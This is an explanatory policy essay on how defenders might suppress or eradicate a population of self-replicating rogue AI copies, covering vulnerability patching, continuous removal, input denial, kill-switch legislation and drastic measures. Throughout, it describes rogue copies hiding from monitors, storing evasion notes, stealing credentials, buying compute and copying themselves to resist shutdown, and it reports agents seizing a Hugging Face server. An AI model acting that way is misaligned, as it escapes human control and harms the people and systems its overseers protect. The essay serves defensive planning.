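Some differences between rogue AI and bacteria favor the AI, and others favor the defenders. Resistance often puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the antibiotic is absent, and Haug and colleagues (2010) found that it declined in Ethiopian villages after mass treatment stopped. Notes on how to avoid detection take almost no resources to keep, so a rogue population would not lose them during a pause in suppression. Copies could also prepare for a method before anyone used it against them. But defenders can change their methods within days, whereas a new antibiotic takes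 years to develop, and they can close a security hole completely.

### What better models give the defenders

Whether defenders can keep changing their methods depends partly on their own AI. Developers can use their strongest models before releasing them and choose who else gets early access. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave open-source developers and companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. A rogue AI population relying on open-weight models would normally reach that level of capability months later.

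The defenders' lead in computing power is far larger. A single security company could afford to rent as much computing power as two million hijacked devices would supply, and the large cloud providers have vastly more.

Glasswing's participants found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. This work helps suppression because each flaw fixed leaves a rogue AI with fewer ways into new machines or back into those that defenders have cleaned.

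A defender who finds a flaw may also know something the attacker doesn't. A company can quietly repair its own software before anyone attacks it, whereas a takedown reveals the defender's method. But the patch gives away some information about the flaw, and criminal tools such as exploit_agent turn patches into attacks. Machines that install the update late may therefore be less safe than they were before its release.

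### Finding flaws and fixing them

Repair has been much slower outside the large companies. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and their maintainers had fixed 75. A serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Help Net Security reported at the time that maintainers had become a major bottleneck.

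The gap has since widened. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 7,349 of 37,966 possible flaws had reached the ledger by 2 November. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, only about 4% of the entries (217) were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 were with the maintainers, and 193 had not yet been reported.

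In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity compared these figures with those of 8 September. Anthropic had added 11,813 findings in eight weeks, while the number of fixes had risen by 15, a ratio of nearly 800 new findings to each new fix.

The comparison is too harsh. More than half of the ledger's entries had appeared since September, so many maintainers had had little time to respond. Garrity himself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed, which suggests that the ledger is out of date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox exceed the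 ledger's total.

Even so, the bottleneck is real, as Anthropic acknowledges. By October it had a list of over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It responded by letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moves much of the work to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were of low severity and nine were undecided. An AI that reports flaws easily but often wrongly can use up the time maintainers need for repairs.

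The number of duplicate reports in the ledger also rose, from two in September to over 1,600 in November. Some may be repeated reports from Anthropic itself, but VulnCheck had predicted that others would find many of the same flaws if the flaws went unfixed for long. If other researchers can find them, an attacker with a similar model can too.

Better models may also relieve the bottleneck by checking reports and by writing and testing repairs. Maintainers would still have to trust the repairs, and device owners would still have to install them. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes an online service that lets owners test their home networks. Among users who came back for a second test, 59 of 67 had removed malware, but only 75 of 151 had dealt with a security weakness. These users cared enough to test their networks twice, so the average owner probably does worse.

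### Does a lead in models become a lead in the field?

A lead helps defenders only if they can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes before the adversary catches up. Suppose defenders get a model seven months before a rogue population gets an equivalent one. If a flaw takes two weeks to find, two weeks to repair and a month for the fix to reach most users, it will be closed for those users five months before the rogue population catches up. If the repair waits eight months for a maintainer, the lead doesn't help, because the rogue population gets its model before the flaw is fixed.

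Companies that control their whole product can make good use of a lead in AI models. Mozilla can find a flaw in Firefox, fix it and send the new version to users within weeks, and cloud providers can do the same across their own servers. Most of the hardware that runs strong models is in data centres, whose owners have the money and motive to protect it, so a lead in models could keep the most capable rogue copies scarce, though it would not keep them out altogether. OpenAI's agents gained full control of a Hugging Face server in July, even though Hugging Face is far better equipped than the owner of a TV box.

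The lead helps much less on the kinds of devices that botnets already infect. Kimwolf got into many TV boxes through a maintenance port that some manufacturers leave open, and Centrum.cz notes that standard Android protects that port in several ways. Finding this weakness did not require a frontier model. Fixing it requires a manufacturer that sends updates or an owner who knows the box is infected, and many boxes have neither.

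A better model also does little to speed up the legal side of a round. AI can help investigators analyse malware and trace servers, but the March seizure also required court warrants, action in three countries and the cooperation of many companies. Until governments arrange that authority in advance, a population that doubles in days will have time to recover while they obtain it.

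## How would the strategy have to change if the adversary can improve?

Periodic suppression leaves an adversary time to improve between rounds. A defender could instead apply continuous pressure, strike at the first signs of growing capability, deny the adversary what it needs to spread, use suppression only to buy time, or eradicate the population while it is small. No government has tried any of these against rogue AI, so the case for each rests mostly on arithmetic and experience with botnets.

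### Continuous pressure

If defenders removed copies every day instead of in rounds, daily removals would have to match daily growth. A population that doubles every seven days grows by 10.4% a day, so defenders would have to remove about 9.4% of its copies each day to hold it level. Over 23 days this undoes as much growth as one round that removes 90%, but the population never grows tenfold. Defenders who held it at 1,000 copies would remove about 2,400 in that time. If they let it grow from 1,000 to 10,000 between rounds, it would average about 3,900 copies, and each round would have to remove 9,000.

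Daily removals also interrupt long projects. A 22-day training job could just fit between two rounds 23 days apart, but under daily removals a machine would have only an 11% chance of lasting that long. A ten-hour fine-tuning job would still finish 96% of the time.

This approach requires constant detection and standing legal authority, which the police who took three months to act against Kimwolf did not have. It probably also requires AI that defenders can use. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, safeguards stopped leading American models from helping to analyse the intrusion, and the company turned to a Chinese model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*.

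*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND assessment, describes two ways to automate the pressure. "Hunter/killer AI" would spread from computer to computer, find the rogue AI and delete it. "Digital vermin" would also spread, but would use up computing power to keep it from the rogue AI. A hunter could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. But Vermeer doubts that a hunter could be independent enough to win and still stay under human control. Digital vermin would ideally have a kill switch, which the rogue AI might find and use.

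Continuous pressure also exposes the defender's methods to survivors every day, so they may adapt sooner than they would under monthly rounds. Copies that those methods cannot reach would keep doubling.

### Acting on signs of growing capability

A defender who waits for an attack before striking will miss an adversary that builds quietly, as Israel missed Hamas's buildup before October 2023. The defender could instead strike when capability grows, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Some signs of growth would be public, such as the release of an open-weight model that replicates better than its predecessors. Others would appear in network traffic. A copy of the AI could reduce those signs by spreading more slowly, but slower spread also helps the defender.

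Defenders could measure growth without seeing every copy, as long as the share they see stays the same. If they can see one copy in ten, and the number they see rises from 50 to 100 in a week, the doubling time is seven days. But if the copies get better at hiding and the visible share halves during that week, the count stays at 50 and the population appears to have stopped growing. The method can therefore fail when the adversary improves. Thorough inspections of randomly chosen devices would help, because they don't rely on the copies revealing themselves.

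Defenders could also capture copies and test them. RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the separate skills that replication requires, including whether a copy can make further copies. The institute does not claim that a model that passes every part could replicate from end to end. Laboratory scores would also be weak evidence of how well copies hide from real defenders.

Better records of legitimate agents would make rogue ones easier to pick out. In September two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, announced a Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the US standards agency, NIST, develop ways to discover and control agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The guidelines would cover how organisations should track agents and verify who built them. Such records could expose a rogue agent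 on a company network, but nobody keeps them for a hijacked TV box.

Acting early also means acting on weaker evidence. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. A government that disabled servers abroad on a mistaken suspicion could start a dispute with the country whose cooperation it would need for the next round of suppression.

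### Denying the inputs

Defenders could make it harder for rogue copies to get computing power, money, insecure devices and access to models, instead of hunting the copies. In the formula for the longest safe interval, these restrictions lengthen the doubling time D, while better hunting lowers the survival fraction s.

| Change | D | s | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 0.1 | about 23 days |
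| Halve the share that survives | 7 days | 0.05 | about 30 days |
| Double the doubling time | 14 days | 0.1 | about 47 days |
| Both | 14 days | 0.05 | about 61 days |

Halving s, the fraction of copies that survive each round, adds seven days to the safe interval between rounds because the copies need one more doubling to recover. Doubling D, their doubling time, adds more than 23 days. Removing copies without slowing their growth could match that only if each round removed 99% of them. Slower growth also still helps if the copies learn to hide. If s rose to 0.2, the safe interval would be 33 days with the longer doubling time and 16 with the shorter one.

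However, doubling D could be as hard as finding the extra copies, and it works only if defenders restrict the input that limits growth. For example, identity checks at cloud companies will do little to slow a population that spreads by breaking into routers. A population could also switch inputs. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes copies that earn money on a freelancing site to pay for computing power, and others that steal credentials to use commercial AI services.

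In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gedeon argued that AI safety researchers were neglecting autonomous replication and should treat it as an urgent danger. People who replied disagreed about how far denial could go. One objection was that rogue agents become easier to detect as their workforce grows, and that while they might get away with crimes, sellers could fairly easily stop them from paying for computing power.

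Others thought this was too optimistic. Untracked GPUs are scattered around the world, and agents could recruit people to buy them in shops or set up sham start-ups to order them. One participant had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without an identity check. Agents working in dozens or hundreds of separate cells might also survive even if police found many of the cells.

The disagreement was narrower than it first appears, because the person who argued most fully that rogue AIs would be hard to shut down also thought the world could keep them out of most of the GPU supply, and did not expect them to match legitimate companies. Denying them GPUs would then be a better way to limit their population than to eliminate it. That is still useful to a defender who mainly wants a longer D or a lower ceiling, but much less so if a small number of copies can cause a disaster.

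### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most prominent American proposal for cutting off access to models is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models, shut out users and suspend suspicious accounts. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use those powers. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the companies would carry out the orders and the government would have no switch of its own.

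Some of the triggers involve harm already done, such as ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Others are early signs, such as a system hiding its actions from monitors, interfering with a shutdown or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. An appeal would not suspend the order.

The bill covers a model only if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing power and its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The power to suspend accounts could be very useful against a rogue population that relied on such a model, but a population running downloaded weights has no provider to carry out a suspension order. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models might also resist a shutdown by copying themselves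 across the internet, and an order to the developer would not stop those copies.

The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a further weakness because a population that doubles every seven days would grow more than fourfold in that time. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test of an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would have applied to the event that prompted it.

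Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Lieu's bill does name who decides, but it defines loss of control to include any case outside testing in which a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This would give officials wide discretion. They could act early, but they might also shut down services that people depend on over a minor fault.

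The bill had not become law by early December. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will join their House leadership. President Trump has favoured self-policing by the industry, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that before the midterm elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, though AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

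On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate kill-switch bill from Republican John Kennedy. Republican Rand Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

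### Suppression as a way to buy time

Suppression might hold for several months even if it could not hold for years, and defenders could use that time to secure the machines a population would spread to, or to prepare to eradicate it. Cybernews quotes Zhou and Freeman as expecting agents to run on all types of hardware, with some agents outside human control. They advise preparing for lasting replicators as well as hardening systems. On their view, suppression will not remove the population, so hardening has to make what remains tolerable.

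In the earlier example, where the survival fraction starts at 0.1 and doubles every six months, a 14-day schedule fails after about eight months. If hardening had doubled D to 14 days by then, the same schedule would last about 14 months, and doubling D again would add only three months. After about 20 months, rounds would remove nothing, and slower growth could only postpone failure. Hardening would therefore have to stop the spread almost completely or make copies easier to find and remove.

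A short campaign also leaves fewer chances to miss a round. With a 2% chance of missing any given round, the chance of missing at least one is about 23% over the 13 fortnightly rounds in six months, compared with 64% over 50 rounds.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a broader case for this use of the time. It discusses another RAND paper, which expresses hope that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. Such safeguards would work equally well against an AI controlled by a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Defenders would not have to find the AI or decide whether it was rogue. But protecting power grids and hospitals does not remove copies from household devices, so a population of them could survive and keep improving, even if it was temporarily unable to cause the most serious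 harm.

The plan fails if the hardening takes longer than the suppression lasts. This is a real risk because fixes already reach open-source software and cheap devices slowly. A quiet period could also weaken the political will to finish the work, leaving defenders with the indefinite campaign they had meant to avoid. Defenders would need to set a deadline, list what to secure by then, and decide what to do if they miss it.

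### Eradicating a small population

Early eradication aims to remove every copy before any gets beyond defenders' reach. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of being out of reach, and the population doubles every seven days.

| Copies running | Days since there were ten | Chance that all are within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90% |
| 50 | 16 | 61% |
| 100 | 23 | 37% |
| 500 | 40 | less than 1% |

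If all 50 copies were within reach, three rounds in quick succession that each removed 90% would leave about a 5% chance that any copy survived. By the time there were 500 copies, at least one would almost certainly be out of reach, and repeating the rounds would not remove it.

This is the only option that could also remove what the population has learned, provided defenders destroy every saved copy of its notes and modified weights. An overreaction would also do much less harm, since it would shut down 50 machines rather than disrupt millions.

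Defenders would struggle to notice so few copies in time. OpenAI took about eight days to notice the Hugging Face break-in on its side, even though the models involved were its own. At the 2.4-hour doubling time implied by Palisade's tests, a population would grow from ten copies to 500 in less than 14 hours. Defenders would need authority to act immediately, perhaps before they knew whether a person was controlling the copies.

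Eradication would also not last if the population had used an open-weight model, because anyone could start another from the same public files. Defenders would then have to expect new populations and try to stop each one while it was small. This would be demanding, but each new population would have to relearn whatever its predecessors had not published or passed on.

### Drastic measures against a large population

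If early eradication failed and a rogue AI became an imminent threat to humanity, a government might consider measures that would be absurd in a lesser emergency. Vermeer examined some that the United States could in principle carry out alone, quickly and worldwide: the AI tools described above, nuclear explosions in space, and a shutdown of the internet.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground can damage electronics. But each explosion would create a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment they would destroy, and a building clad in metal can weaken the field tenfold. Other nuclear powers might mistake the operation for a first strike. It could also do more harm to people's power and communications than to an AI with shielded machines or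 backups.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might not work. Vermeer considers the easiest target to be the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve operators, nine of them based in the United States, run its 13 root servers. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI that had stored the addresses would not need them. Another method is to make the largest network providers withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, which would require control of many companies outside the United States. Physically disconnecting 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points, along with key undersea cables, could disrupt most traffic, though some would still get through by other routes.

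These shutdowns would not delete any copies, and defenders would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. If the population doubles every seven days, a shutdown that stopped it from spreading for a week would save the defender one doubling, the same as halving the survival fraction in a single round. The damage from a shutdown would far outweigh that gain. A shutdown would also keep copies from coordinating attacks, which might justify it in an extreme emergency.

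Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work, though still highly speculative. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse wherever defenders could identify the targets. Those measures depend on cooperation between governments and companies, which takes time to arrange. He therefore recommends planning local, national and regional responses before a crisis, but considers it even more important to prevent a rogue AI from spreading worldwide.
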